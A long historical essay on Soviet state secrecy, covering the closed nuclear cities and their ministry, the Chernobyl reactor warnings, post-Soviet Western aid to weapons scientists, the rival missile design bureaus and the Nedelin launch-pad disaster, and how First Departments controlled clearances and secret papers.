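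| Zlatoust-36 | Trekhgorny | 1952 | 33,000 | Warhead assembly |
| Penza-19 | Zarechny | 1954 | 64,000 | Warhead electronics and assembly |
| Chelyabinsk-70 | Snezhinsk | 1955 | 49,000 | Weapons design |
| Krasnoyarsk-45 | Zelenogorsk | 1956 | 67,000 | Enriched uranium |

After the first bomb test, the government built a second version of nearly everything. The plant at Lesnoy duplicated Avangard, the assembly plant at Sarov, and eventually became the largest of the four. Seversk and Zheleznogorsk made plutonium, as Ozersk did. At Zheleznogorsk the reactors and the chemical works were 200 to 250 metres underground, inside a mountain, and the staff commuted by electric train.

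Planners designed Avangard to make two or three bombs a month. One man, from a shop of about thirty people, later said he had assembled several thousand warheads there in fourteen years. Bukharin and colleagues infer that Avangard, the smallest of the assembly plants, could make several hundred a year. They estimate that the whole complex was making or rebuilding 2,000 to 3,000 warheads a year around 1990.

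The ministry also enriched uranium at Angarsk, an open city near Lake Baikal. Angarsk never made weapons-grade uranium, but its plant used the same process as the early plants in the closed cities and was reputed to be the most efficient of them. Enrichment evidently did not require closing a whole city, though the state may still have wanted to close those where the product could go straight into a bomb.

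### How the ministry supplied itself

Money alone bought little in the Soviet economy because planners rationed materials. A manager with a full budget could still wait months for pipes or cement. The atomic project had first claim on other ministries' output, and over time it also acquired its own suppliers.

When Avangard produced its first bomb in 1951, it still depended heavily on outside suppliers. An aviation plant near Moscow cast the metal shells, a Leningrad factory assembled them, and a chemical plant in the Gorky region made the explosives. Two Moscow factories made bomb casings and automatic components, and both belonged to the nuclear ministry by the 1990s.

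The interior ministry had used prisoners to build the first cities. In 1953 the atomic project took over that ministry's industrial construction directorate, and Minsredmash then had its own building organisations and large numbers of conscripts to work in them. A separate supply service ran the shops and canteens. The enrichment complex at Novouralsk employed about 15,000 people in the early 1990s, including some farmers.

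The hospitals belonged to a special directorate of the health ministry, created in 1947, which served the nuclear industry and kept its findings from ordinary doctors. To train staff for the nuclear project, a munitions college was converted into what became the Moscow Engineering Physics Institute, and branches opened in several closed cities so that young people there could qualify without leaving. The state assigned graduates to their first jobs, which helped recruitment, but ministries still competed for the best graduates. *Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer, 2000) lists what the remote science cities could offer recruits, including good schools for their children and the most coveted state medals.

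Minsredmash even mined gold in Uzbekistan and manufactured fertiliser, because it already had mines and chemical works that could do so.

Very few officials could ask what all this cost. The published state budget had no entry for nuclear weapons, and under the 1945 edict the project reported only to the people directly above it. An outsider with access to the figures might have asked when the country would have enough plutonium. Thirteen graphite reactors made plutonium for weapons, and the first of them closed in May and June 1987, half a year after Slavsky retired. His departure may have contributed to the closures, but arms talks and the end of the arsenal's growth could explain them just as well.

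### What the ministry gained in speed and lost in outside checks

The first enrichment plant at Novouralsk started in 1948. Its machines ran too hot and the air was too humid, so the uranium gas decomposed inside them, and the plant could enrich uranium to only 70 percent uranium-235. The directorate sent this material to Lesnoy, where an electromagnetic plant brought it up to the required 90 percent. Meanwhile, engineers at Novouralsk sealed the machines in an airtight steel enclosure and built a shop to dry the air and a liquid-nitrogen station to chill the cooling water. The plant reached 90 percent on its own in 1950.

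By 1953, three larger plants had followed on the same site, which then had 15,000 machines and used 250 megawatts of electricity. An ordinary ministry would have had to bargain with several others for the second factory, the nitrogen station and the power. High priority made the original mistake much quicker to fix.

But nobody outside was looking for mistakes. In 1950, managers at Ozersk introduced a process to remove radioactivity from their most dangerous waste, so they could store less of it and release the rest into the Techa River. The process did not work as intended, and leaking cooling pipes added more contamination, which nobody measured. The managers discovered these problems only in July 1951.

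The RBMK, the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, is a better test of how much harm the ministry's independence did, because early warnings gave the designers years to act. Institutes under Minsredmash had designed it, drawing on their experience with plutonium reactors. The ministry ran the first one, near Leningrad, from 1973. But Chernobyl belonged to the Ministry of Energy and Electrification, whose engineers had to rely on what the designers told them.

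The reactor had two dangerous properties. When its cooling water turned to steam, the chain reaction could speed up, especially at low power. The control rods, meant to stop the reaction, had graphite sections on their lower ends that could briefly speed it up at the bottom of the reactor as the rods went in.

In November 1975, operators restarting the Leningrad reactor lost control of the power in one part of it and damaged the fuel. The ministry kept the accident secret, and staff at other plants never received a full account. In 1983, tests on a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania revealed the problem with the rods. This time the designers wrote to the other plants and promised changes, but they had not made them by 1986, apparently because they thought the dangerous conditions would never arise.

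The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers at first mainly blamed the operators at Chernobyl, who had broken rules during a badly planned test. Their revised 1992 report, INSAG-7, gave much more weight to the reactor's design and to the neglected warnings.

Secrecy does not explain all of this, since the 1983 letter did pass from one ministry to another and changed very little. Open industries also lose warnings. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the manufacturer did not pass the lesson on to Three Mile Island, where the same fault contributed to a partial meltdown in 1979. But a presidential commission published an account of this within seven months, and American regulators then forced changes on the whole industry. After the Leningrad accident, nobody outside Minsredmash could do this. The Soviet Union created a separate state committee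 for nuclear safety only in 1983, and it had little power over the designers. It seems fair to say that the ministry's independence made the reactor's faults far easier to leave uncorrected but did not cause them.

After the Chernobyl explosion, Minsredmash's builders enclosed the wrecked reactor in concrete and steel by the end of November 1986. Slavsky retired that month, aged 88. In 1989 the government merged Minsredmash with the ministry that by then ran the civilian nuclear power stations, to improve oversight. The merger brought designers and operators together, but it also concentrated even more of the industry in one organisation.

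### The money stops

The cities depended completely on one customer, the state. After 1991, production of new warheads fell to less than a tenth of its 1990 level, and the Russian government often failed to pay even for the work it still wanted. According to the International Reporting Project, residents grew food in their gardens because the shops were often bare.

At Chelyabinsk-70 the director, Vladimir Nechai, borrowed from banks to pay wages. By autumn 1996 many staff had received no pay since May or June. Nechai's deputy, quoted in *Bills drive top Russian scientist to suicide* (Reeves 1996), said the laboratory had written to the president, the parliament and the prime minister and received no reply. On 30 October colleagues found Nechai dead in his office, with a pistol beside him and a note in which he asked to be buried in the town.

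Physics Today's *Suicide and Resignation at Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs Symbolizes Plight of Scientists* quotes a physicist at the laboratory who said the pain of facing unpaid workers was "possibly the main reason" for the suicide. Nobody can know that for certain, but Russians took the death as a sign of the poor state of their science. The director of Arzamas-16, Vladimir Belugin, had resigned a few weeks earlier. Scientists there gave ill health as the reason, though he had also been frustrated with the ministry.

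In December more than 100 representatives of the weapons factories picketed the government's headquarters in Moscow. A union official said the state owed the workers 1.3 trillion roubles, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Nuclear Weapons Workers Protest* (1996). That was more than $200 million at the exchange rate of the time.

Western governments worried more about what unpaid workers might do than about the wages themselves. The GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, described the danger that unemployed weapons scientists would sell sensitive information to other countries or to terrorists. Iran, Iraq and North Korea were the countries mentioned most often.

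### Western programmes that paid scientists to stay

The first large response was the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Sweden gave it $140 million in roughly its first three years. It paid Russian weapons scientists directly for civilian research, bypassing the ministry and the laboratory directors. By the time Nechai died, 1,300 of the 5,000 scientists at Chelyabinsk-70 were receiving its money. The centre's first director was Glenn Schweitzer, the American administrator who wrote about the science cities. He estimated that it reached about 15,000 of the 60,000 people in the former Soviet Union who had worked on weapons of mass destruction and their missiles.

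The US National Research Council reviewed the centre and judged it successful and effective in reducing the incentive to sell expertise. It probably did reduce that incentive, since a grant mattered a great deal to someone without a salary. It is unclear how many sales the centre prevented, because the scientists also had families in the cities, and the state's continuing controls on what they could say and where they could travel may have prevented some sales too.

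Russia and the United States agreed on the Nuclear Cities Initiative in September 1998. It was supposed to create lasting civilian jobs in the closed cities, starting with Sarov, Snezhinsk and Zheleznogorsk, so that Russia could shrink its weapons complex. Russian officials said they needed 30,000 to 50,000 new jobs. American officials at one point expected to spend as much as $600 million over five years.

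GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001) reported poor results after two years. The programme had spent $15.9 million, 70 percent of it in the United States, mostly at the national laboratories that managed the projects. Overhead made up 41 percent of what those laboratories spent in the United States. In Russia, the 26 projects employed about 370 people, mainly part-time. The programme had spent about $43,000 for each of them, enough to have paid a Russian scientist for years. Most of the scientists on the programme were still drawing a government salary for weapons work.

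About half the projects had no direct connection with jobs and paid for things like medical equipment and school exchanges. American officials argued that these would make the cities more attractive to investors, but none of the businesspeople the auditors interviewed agreed.

The most productive project was a computing centre in Sarov, which accounted for about 40 percent of the work. The centre began after a set of 16 fast American-made computers reached the weapons institute in violation of US export law. Russia agreed to move them to an open building if the programme would support a civilian centre there. By early 2001 the centre had a pilot contract for banking software and another for modelling engines. The other showpiece was a plan to make kidney dialysis equipment in former warhead assembly buildings at Avangard, with about 150 jobs at first.

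GAO was judging the programme in its early years, when start-up costs are high, and Congress had cut its funding to $7.5 million for 2000. But better management could not have solved the underlying problem. NTI names restricted access and remoteness among the main obstacles to private investment, and foreigners needed at least 45 days to get permission to enter. Businesses usually go elsewhere if they cannot visit a partner's factory. Some Russian officials also suspected that the programme was a way to get weapons data.

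Schweitzer helped organise a study that compared Snezhinsk with two nuclear towns without high fences, Obninsk and Zarechny (not the Zarechny formerly called Penza-19). It found that physical and intellectual isolation had worsened Snezhinsk's economic problems. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because Obninsk is fairly close to Moscow, which would have helped it with or without a fence.

A sister programme, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, had been running throughout the former Soviet Union since 1994. By late 2007 it had 929 projects under way or finished at about 200 sites, according to Bellona (2008). The US Department of Energy said the programme had engaged more than 16,770 scientists. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined such claims and found that they overstated the programme's success, and FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* notes that the total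 included people with no weapons experience.

Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian institutes also told the auditors that the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. A programme meant to stop old weapons scientists from leaving may therefore have helped the institutes train new ones. Arnaudo's *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program* says some members of Congress were also worried because certain institutes on the programme were supplying technology and expertise for the nuclear power station Russia was building at Bushehr in Iran.

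The two kinds of programme had different aims, so judging one against the other can be unfair. Grants kept physicists in Snezhinsk occupied for a few years. Making the town able to support itself without nuclear weapons work would have taken far more money, and probably opening it to outsiders. The Nuclear Cities agreement lapsed in 2003 after a dispute over legal liability, and Russia left the science centre in 2015.

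### The closed nuclear cities today

All ten cities are still closed. Their plants now belong to Rosatom, the state corporation that replaced the nuclear ministry in 2007, and the towns are municipalities under the 1992 law on closed territories (ZATO). Visitors need permission to enter, and outsiders generally need special permission to buy a flat, which keeps the property market small.

For some years the cities' tax rules were a bigger attraction than their nuclear work. Because the cities could keep their taxes, some local officials took bribes to let outside companies register there and avoid tax. The government abolished the tax benefits in 2001. The cities have since relied more openly on federal grants, which partly compensate them for the costs of being closed.

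The nuclear cities' populations were still rising slowly in the 1990s. Pensioners moved in to live with relatives, because there was little crime and the housing was good by Russian standards. Several have since shrunk. By the 2010 census, Novouralsk had fallen from about 96,000 people to 85,000, and Ozersk from 88,000 to 82,000.

Bukharin and colleagues report that residents of the nuclear cities still favoured keeping the fence in the late 1990s, even though the special supplies it once protected had gone. Zarechny, the former Penza-19, had almost no military production left by 1999 and seemed about to open. The government planned to end nuclear weapons work there by 2003, but the town still has its checkpoints more than twenty years later.

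## Missile design bureaus hidden in ordinary cities

The nuclear cities made the warheads, but the engineers who designed the missiles that carried them mostly lived in ordinary towns. Sergei Korolev, the former prisoner whose R-7 rocket launched Sputnik in October 1957, ran a design bureau in Podlipki, just outside Moscow. Podlipki was part of a town that appeared on maps, and Soviet citizens could get there by suburban train.

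The bureau began inside a missile institute called NII-88 and separated from it in 1956 as OKB-1, according to the introduction to *Rockets and People* (2011), the memoirs of Chertok, one of Korolev's deputies. In 1966 it became the Central Design Bureau of Experimental Machine Building. By then it belonged to the Ministry of General Machine Building, whose name, like Minsredmash's, revealed little about its work.

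Employees could tell their families that they worked at a "mailbox", but not what they designed there. It is hard to know how well they followed this rule at home, since many of their neighbours were colleagues.

### Why the public could not know Korolev's name

In 1958 Nikita Khrushchev promised that the rocket designers' names and photographs would become public one day, but said that for now enemy agents might try to destroy such people. Siddiqi (2008), who quotes this statement in *Soviet rocket man was known in West*, casts doubt on it by noting that Igor Kurchatov was at least as valuable to the state, yet his name was well known and he travelled to the West.

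Khrushchev's son Sergei, himself a rocket engineer, later gave two other explanations for Korolev's anonymity. A KGB chief had told him that Korolev's name hardly needed protecting, but that the enemy would waste its limited resources looking for it. Sergei also said that his father credited Sputnik to the whole Soviet people because honouring Korolev alone would have enraged the other chief designers.

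Designers' names often appeared in public lists of academicians and prizewinners, but the censors hid their connection with rockets. Korolev could still publish under his own name in September 1957, but that December *Pravda* printed his first article under the pseudonym "Professor K. Sergeyev". Valentin Glushko, who designed the engines, wrote as "Professor G. V. Petrovich", and Chertok as "Boris Yevseyev". All three pseudonyms rearranged parts of the men's real names. Two academicians with little part in the programme, Leonid Sedov and Anatoly Blagonravov, spoke for it abroad.

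Soviet secrecy about missile design confused American intelligence for years. In 1960 the CIA, relying largely on Germans who had returned from the Soviet Union, knew that Korolev had been a chief designer in 1951 but not what he had done since. In April 1961 it believed that a commission of the Academy of Sciences directed the space programme, although the commission was only a cover.

In 1964, researchers at the Library of Congress in Washington identified Korolev as the chief designer of the Vostok spaceship, using a book that Soviet censors had approved. An essay in it mentioned that the chief designer had given a paper at a rocketry conference in the mid-1930s. The designer had also sent his new book to the space pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who did not know the designer's address. Only two major Soviet books on rockets had appeared in 1934 and 1935. Tsiolkovsky had met and corresponded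 with the author of one, Mikhail Tikhonravov, so the chief designer had to be the author of the other, Korolev.

By the mid-1960s, secrecy hid Korolev better from Soviet citizens than from Americans. *Fortune* magazine named him eight days before he died on 14 January 1966, while most Soviet citizens first heard of him from his obituary. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Chief Designer* (2018) reports that even some cosmonauts who worked with him did not know his name. That is hard to believe of the first group of cosmonauts, since a photograph from May 1961 shows him at a seaside resort with Yuri Gagarin and five others.

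### German engineers on Gorodomlya Island

NII-88 also had a branch much more isolated than its main site. Early on 22 October 1946, Soviet forces in occupied Germany put nearly 7,000 specialists and family members on 92 trains to the Soviet Union. About 500 were rocket engineers and their families, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*. The authorities voided the contracts that had allowed them to stay in Germany. When Helmut Gröttrup, the leading rocket engineer among them, asked when he could go home, the armaments minister, Dmitry Ustinov, joked that he could leave once he was able to fly round the world in a rocket.

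The ministry had planned to isolate the German engineers before they left Germany. On 31 August it had secretly ordered a "Branch No. 1" of NII-88, which would use them while keeping them away from the institute's main work. Zak's *History of the Gorodomlya Island* describes the site as a forested island in Lake Seliger, about 200 miles north-west of Moscow, that had previously housed a biological research station. Barbed wire ran round the whole shore, and armed guards watched the two piers. German housewives could shop in the nearest town every two weeks with an escort, and the market traders raised their prices on those days. When the ice began to thaw in spring, nobody could cross for days or even weeks.

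The island, whose address was "Ostashkov, Mailbox No. 1", had a tennis court, a theatre group and neat gardens, but some families shared a two-room flat with another family. *Gorodomlya Island* (Albring and Kuhlmann-Walter), a memoir by the team's aerodynamicist with an editor's commentary, describes how people organised cultural activities to ward off "barbed-wire psychosis".

The Germans had a wind tunnel, an electronics laboratory and an engine test stand. Their first big project, the G-1, was an improved version of Germany's wartime V-2 missile. Soviet reviewers praised it in December 1948 but did not approve it for development. Gröttrup learned that Korolev had already received approval for a competing missile, the R-2, which had a detachable warhead like the one proposed for the G-1.

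In April 1949 Ustinov came to the island and asked for a missile that could carry three tonnes 3,000 kilometres. He did not tell the Germans that Korolev's team was working to the same requirement for its R-3. Gröttrup's group considered about ten layouts and chose a slim, conical single-stage rocket. Soviet commissions took away the drawings and came back with questions, but they never told the designers what became of their work. By the end of 1950 many of the Germans were discouraged.

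This parallel work only superficially resembled the competition between the nuclear laboratories at Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, which reviewed each other's designs and could test their own. The Germans could do neither, so they could not learn from Korolev's mistakes or show that their own idea was better. Korolev's side did get a second opinion from them, but how much it used is still disputed, partly because Western newspapers credited the Germans with Sputnik while East German ones denied them any part in it. The aerodynamicist Werner Albring thought both claims were exaggerated. He considered the Sputnik rocket a genuine Soviet design that the Germans had "supported and helped".

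In December 1950 the ministry asked for a missile that burned its fuel with nitric acid, which the army wanted because liquid oxygen evaporates while a rocket waits to launch. Gröttrup refused to lead the work, citing the danger of testing engines with the toxic acid. He later lost his house and part of his salary, but nobody arrested him. The Soviets kept the Germans away from important missile work for a long period before sending them home, so that their knowledge would be out of date. Most left in June 1952 and the last in November 1953.

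### Dnepropetrovsk, a city closed only to foreigners

Yuzhmash, one of the largest Soviet missile factories, was in the middle of Dnepropetrovsk in Ukraine. It also made tractors, a product it could show the public. Mikhail Yangel, who had run NII-88, designed missiles there as head of OKB-586.

The KGB closed Dniepropetrovsk to foreigners in 1959 because of its missile plant. The city had 917,000 people in 1970 and nearly 1.2 million in 1989 (Zhuk, 2008, *Popular Culture, Identity, and Soviet Youth in Dniepropetrovsk, 1959–84*). No regime office could check the post and conversations of so many people as thoroughly as at Arzamas-16. The KGB tried to monitor their cultural tastes instead, and sent the regional party committee monthly reports on the ideological mood.

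Radio was the main problem. Students built transmitters and broadcast foreign pop music, and the police counted 475 "radio hooligans" in 1970 and 685 in 1971. The KGB also examined at least a thousand letters that people in the region had sent to foreign stations in 1967. Most writers wanted records, dance manuals or their favourite songs, and the censors found no criticism of the Soviet system. One sixteen-year-old asked the BBC for chewing gum and the Rolling Stones' "19th Nervous Breakdown", which the letter attributed to the Beatles.

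Some records came from L'viv, a western Ukrainian city with many Polish visitors. Others came from privileged local families. Zhuk recalls in The World's *How rock and roll brought Soviet Union down* (2013) that the children of KGB and party officials copied and sold music their parents had brought back from abroad. Police arrested more than 200 black-market traders in six months of 1972, but by the early 1980s the KGB admitted that its efforts had failed.

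Residents could also go abroad. Zhuk found in *Rock and Rolling the Soviet Rocket City* that the KGB made the trade unions cut the number of people on their foreign tours from 613 to 551 in 1961. By 1976 the number had risen to 4,931, still only about one in 700 of the region's inhabitants. Tourists travelled in groups with approved leaders, who reported to the KGB afterwards.

In a review of Zhuk's later book, Bushnell points out that rock music followed the same course here as in open Soviet cities, which suggests that the ban on foreigners had little effect on the music. He also thinks Zhuk repeats official claims too readily, such as a report by the Komsomol, the Communist youth league, that foreign radio had increased drinking among young people by 35 percent.

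The closure was meant to keep foreign observers away from the missile plant and its staff. Teenagers with Beatles tapes knew nothing about engines, so none of this shows that the closure failed to protect the plant. The KGB worried that new habits might weaken secrecy, but it took other risks with the city. It would not let former political prisoners from western Ukraine, whom it considered dangerous nationalists, go home, and by 1967 more than a thousand of them had settled in the Dnepropetrovsk region.

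### The launch-pad explosion of October 1960

Yangel's R-16 was meant to replace the R-7 as a weapon. Its fuel and nitric acid-based oxidiser ignited on contact and could stay in the tanks for some time. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* cites Chertok's account that the first launch was due in July 1961. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, commander of the missile forces, wanted it before 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the revolution.

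RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* reconstructs what happened from documents and survivors' accounts. Crews fuelled the missile on 23 October at the Tyuratam range in Kazakhstan, now better known as Baikonur, and the missile soon began to leak. That evening a faulty control panel burst the wrong set of membranes, which let propellant into the first stage's pipes. The missile could now stand for only two days, and there was no procedure for draining it. By some accounts, Nedelin shouted down a proposal to drain it, saying there would be no time for such things in a nuclear war.

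The next day the crews repaired the missile while it was full of fuel. Nedelin came to the pad, and no officer there was senior enough to send him away. The head of the range had a chair brought for him, and Nedelin sat within 20 metres of the missile. Technicians had left the switch that controlled the startup sequence of the missile's systems in the wrong position. The batteries were already on when someone reset it, so the switch opened the valve that started the second-stage engine. The flame burned through the full tank below. About 250 people were near the missile, and at least 92 died, including Nedelin. Yangel survived because he had gone to smoke a cigarette.

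Secrecy made the disaster worse. According to one account, guards refused to let the engineer carrying the only diagram of the missile's electrical system onto the pad. Officials at first refused to tell the hospital which chemical had poisoned the survivors. Newspapers announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and officials advised the families of the other dead to tell the same story. Even a secret list of the dead records some civilians' employers as post office boxes, such as "PO Box 6, Moscow".

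Despite the concealment, a commission under Leonid Brezhnev arrived the next morning, promised to punish nobody, and traced the accident to a fault in the control system and operations done in the wrong order. It recommended more tests and better safety rules, but also wanted the pad repaired within 10 to 15 days so that launches could resume in November. The R-16 first flew in February 1961, and the first missiles went on duty before the end of that year. *Disaster at the Cosmodrome* (Oberg, 1990) suggests that the loss of experienced engineers delayed the missile and so helped bring about the Cuban missile crisis, but the quick deployment makes this doubtful.

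It is less clear how far the lessons spread beyond the commission. In 1989 Aleksandr Bolotin, a young officer at the range, published the first Soviet account of the disaster. According to Oberg, Bolotin thought a technician had probably plugged a cable into the wrong socket, although the commission had established the real cause 29 years earlier. His mistake proves little about what specialists knew, but it suggests that the findings were not routinely read even at the range where the men had died. People there passed on the story by word of mouth, and the range's museum displayed a scorched notebook without a label. Museum staff told Oberg that they regularly had to destroy records.

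In 1980 a rocket exploded during fuelling at Plesetsk, in northern Russia, killing about 50 men. A secret inquiry blamed the launch crew. Specialists traced the danger to a defective filter only after a similar explosion nearly happened the following year. The industry could correct its mistakes in secret, but the dead men's colleagues and families had no way to challenge the first verdict.

### The rival chief designers and the N1 Moon rocket

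Four chief designers dominated the Soviet missile and space programmes.

| Designer | Bureau | Place | Main work | Officially identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergei Korolev | OKB-1 | Podlipki | R-7, Sputnik, Vostok | 1966, at his death |
| Valentin Glushko | OKB-456 | Khimki, near Moscow | Rocket engines | 1971, while alive |
| Mikhail Yangel | OKB-586 | Dnepropetrovsk | R-16 and later missiles | 1971, at his death |
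| Vladimir Chelomei | OKB-52 | Reutov, near Moscow | Cruise missiles, Proton rocket | 1984, at his death |

These men knew of each other's plans despite the secrecy between their bureaus. Korolev and Glushko sat on an informal Council of Chief Designers. Glushko also served on the state commission for the R-16 with Pavel Zernov and Yevgeny Negin, who had both worked at Arzamas-16. The rivalry had advantages for weapons development. The R-7 was a fine space launcher but a poor missile because it needed liquid oxygen and huge launch pads, and Yangel gave the army an alternative that Korolev was reluctant to build.

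A Moon landing was different, because the country could barely afford one project. The N1 rocket, which Korolev began developing in 1960, was to be about as tall as the American Saturn V. Korolev wanted engines that burned kerosene with liquid oxygen. Glushko, who had struggled with unstable combustion in large engines of this kind, insisted on the toxic propellants that Yangel used. Korolev did not want to launch a crew on them, and the 1960 explosion must have strengthened his view. The two also had a personal grievance. The police had arrested both in 1938, and Korolev reportedly believed that Glushko had testified against him.

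The country's most experienced engine designer did not work on its largest rocket. Korolev turned instead to Nikolai Kuznetsov, who made jet engines and had little experience with rockets. The Federation of American Scientists lists Kuznetsov's bureau under the aviation ministry. His engines were fairly small, so the first stage needed thirty.

Chelomei had gained a powerful patron in Nikita Khrushchev, whose son Sergei he hired in 1958. In 1960 he took over the bureau of Vladimir Myasishchev, who had once been imprisoned with Tupolev. The Soviet government ordered a Moon landing in August 1964, more than three years after President Kennedy had announced the American one. It assigned the landing to Korolev and a separate flight around the Moon to Chelomei. The two projects had different rockets and spacecraft. Yangel had also proposed a heavy rocket.

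Nikita Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964. Within about a year, the government cancelled Chelomei's lunar spacecraft and ordered Korolev's bureau to supply one for Chelomei's rocket. Because the bureaus remained just as secret as before, this is good evidence that patronage rather than secrecy had kept the two efforts apart.

Secrecy probably did its damage at the government level. Because the government never announced a lunar programme, it did not have to defend a plan or a budget in public, and it could put off choosing between the competing designers. According to Siddiqi, most Western observers still believed in the late 1960s that a single organisation ran everything.

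Because of the delay and the shortage of money, Korolev decided not to build a stand for testing the complete first stage on the ground. Each engine could fire only once, so engineers tested two from every batch of six and installed the other four untested. All four N1 launches, between February 1969 and November 1972, failed while the first stage was burning. The second destroyed its launch pad less than three weeks before Americans landed on the Moon.

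James Oberg argued that Korolev's early death may have been the main reason no cosmonaut reached the Moon. Korolev could win more support from ministers than his successor, Vasily Mishin. But Korolev himself had chosen Kuznetsov's engines and decided against the test stand.

In 1974 Glushko took over Korolev's old bureau and stopped the N1, although two more rockets with improved engines were nearly ready. Kuznetsov was ordered to scrap the engines but stored them instead. An American company bought some in the 1990s, and in 2013 two of them powered the first flight of the Antares rocket. Another failed in 2014 and destroyed an Antares, but several successful flights suggest that Kuznetsov's design could work. The N1's builders had needed more time and a way to test the engines together.

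## First Departments: how secret papers and people were controlled, and at what cost

Korolev's and Yangel's missile bureaus were in unfenced towns, so they had to protect their secrets by controlling papers and staff inside the building. The First Department did much of this work, holding an institute's secret papers and checking who could see them. State enterprises and offices had such departments from 1922, called "secret departments" until 1965. Lezina's *Soviet state security and the regime of secrecy*, based largely on KGB papers in Lithuanian and Ukrainian archives, reports that even bakeries, dairies and sewing factories had them. Siddiqi quotes an engineer who said that secrecy accompanied people throughout life, "even if you had nothing to do with it".

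### How an engineer got a clearance

In 1975, the rules forbade a radar institute to give an engineer a senior post involving top-secret work unless the engineer had a clearance. The institute and the KGB agreed in advance which jobs involved such work. A Form 3 clearance gave access to secret papers, Form 2 to top-secret ones, and Form 1 to those "of special importance". Form 4, introduced in 1965, did not need the KGB's approval. Typists, laboratory assistants and workshop staff needed clearances too if their work brought them near secrets.

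The engineer handed in an autobiography, a questionnaire and a list of close relatives. The First Department looked through them and applied to the KGB. For Forms 1 and 2, the KGB searched its own and police records for the previous five years, wherever the applicant had lived and worked. For Form 3, it went back one year. If the applicant had relatives or acquaintances in a capitalist country, the KGB's foreign intelligence branch also searched its files. Frequent changes of job or address looked suspicious, as did repeated moves between defence plants.

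The 1972 rules listed grounds for refusing access, including a conviction for a serious state crime, contact with relatives in capitalist countries, unofficial contact with foreigners, and having once emigrated. The KGB could also simply call a person's access "undesirable". Managers could not tell applicants that the KGB had turned them down, so they had to invent another reason. Lezina notes that most employees knew about the KGB's role anyway.

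An engineer who received clearance signed a pledge of secrecy. The engineer could then have no contact with foreigners outside official duties, under a rule that dated from 1948, and travelling abroad or emigrating became much harder. The KGB had to renew the clearance if the engineer married. The engineer could lose the clearance, and sometimes the job, if a document went missing or a relative applied to emigrate. In return, the state paid a salary supplement for secret work, and closed institutes had better holiday homes and supplies than most workplaces.

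### What happened to a secret document

Engineers had to write secret calculations in notebooks issued by the First Department. The pages were numbered and stitched together so that nobody could remove one unnoticed. Engineers collected their notebooks in the morning and returned them at the end of the day. If the notes became a report, the First Department registered and stored it.

A list of state secrets determined how secret the report was. The list had 12 sections in 1926, 17 in 1956, 79 in 1959 and 146 in 1980. The government published it up to 1956, but from 1959 the list itself was secret. This may explain part of the jump between 1956 and 1959, because a secret list could describe in detail what a public one could only hint at. But the number of secret subjects also grew. In 1983, two civilian ministries, for construction and fuel, issued lists that covered subjects such as fires,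 explosions and the total number of workers killed in accidents across a ministry.

From then on, someone was always personally responsible for the report until it reached the archive or the First Department destroyed it. Harrison, in *Secret Leviathan*, traces both this rule and compartmentation to the Bolshevik party's habits of secrecy. To read the report, a colleague needed the right clearance and a reason, and had to sign for it. The rules treated a document as safe if it came back on time, and the spy Adolf Tolkachev later exploited this by photographing papers before returning them.

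The authorities were particularly worried about copying. In the early 1950s the engineer Vladimir Fridkin designed a Soviet photocopier, and colleagues at his institute began asking him to copy articles from foreign journals. The KGB had the machine dismantled and stopped its development. Government offices could later import copiers if foreign currency was available, but in 1974 Moscow refused the Lithuanian KGB's request for a Xerox because it could not spare the dollars.

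An engineer who wanted to publish needed the institute's own experts to certify that the manuscript contained no secrets, and then needed approval from Glavlit, the censorship office. Glavlit could block a manuscript even if it used only open sources. In 1949 Fedor Maiorov, who headed a university department in Moscow, submitted the first Soviet textbook on electronic computers. Glavlit blocked it for two years, even though the printers had already set the type (Gerovitch, *'Mathematical Machines' of the Cold War*, 2001). Maiorov appealed to the Communist Party's Central Committee, which consulted the ministry that was building computers. The ministry agreed to let the military publishing house publish it, but only as a classified book.

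### Who gave the orders

| Person or office | Main work | Answered to |
|---|---|---|
| First Department | Secret papers, first stage of clearance checks | Deputy director for regime |
| Regime department | Passes, gates, secret products and tests | Deputy director for regime |
| Deputy director for regime | Both departments, the cipher office, guards and fire service | The director, and usually the KGB as well |
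| KGB officer assigned to the site | Informers, counterintelligence | The local KGB |

Lezina finds that most of the First Department's staff worked for the institute and were not KGB officers, though many Soviet employees assumed they were. The KGB did have a say in appointing and dismissing the department's chiefs.

The deputy director for regime was usually a KGB officer from the agency's "active reserve" of officers working under cover in civilian organisations. Nuclear sites had such deputies from 1947, missile plants from 1955 and all other defence plants from 1963. Besides running the guards and the paperwork, the deputy could recruit informers. Because he also worked for the KGB, overruling him on security must have been risky for the director of a secret institute.

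The KGB officer assigned to the site had a separate network of informers. From 1962 the officers who ran informers at a plant also handled its higher clearances. This gave them leverage over employees who kept their clearance despite something awkward in their files.

The KGB liked to recruit First Department staff as informers. It kept doing so after the head of counterintelligence complained in 1972 that they were of limited use against foreign spies, because their jobs barred them from meeting foreigners or going abroad.

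It is hard to tell how many spies all this stopped. In 1986 the Ukrainian KGB's industrial branch was watching 2,413 sites and reported foiling five attempts to pass secrets to foreign intelligence services. That year the republic's KGB opened ten preliminary files on suspected espionage and 285 on anti-Soviet agitation. The KGB chief in Vilnius said in 1985 that 85 percent of the tip-offs his industrial officers checked concerned "ideological sabotage", a category that included Western records and videotapes. Lezina concludes that the secrecy rules had become a way to control millions of employees politically. These figures support that conclusion, although the low number of spy cases could also mean that the checks deterred spying.

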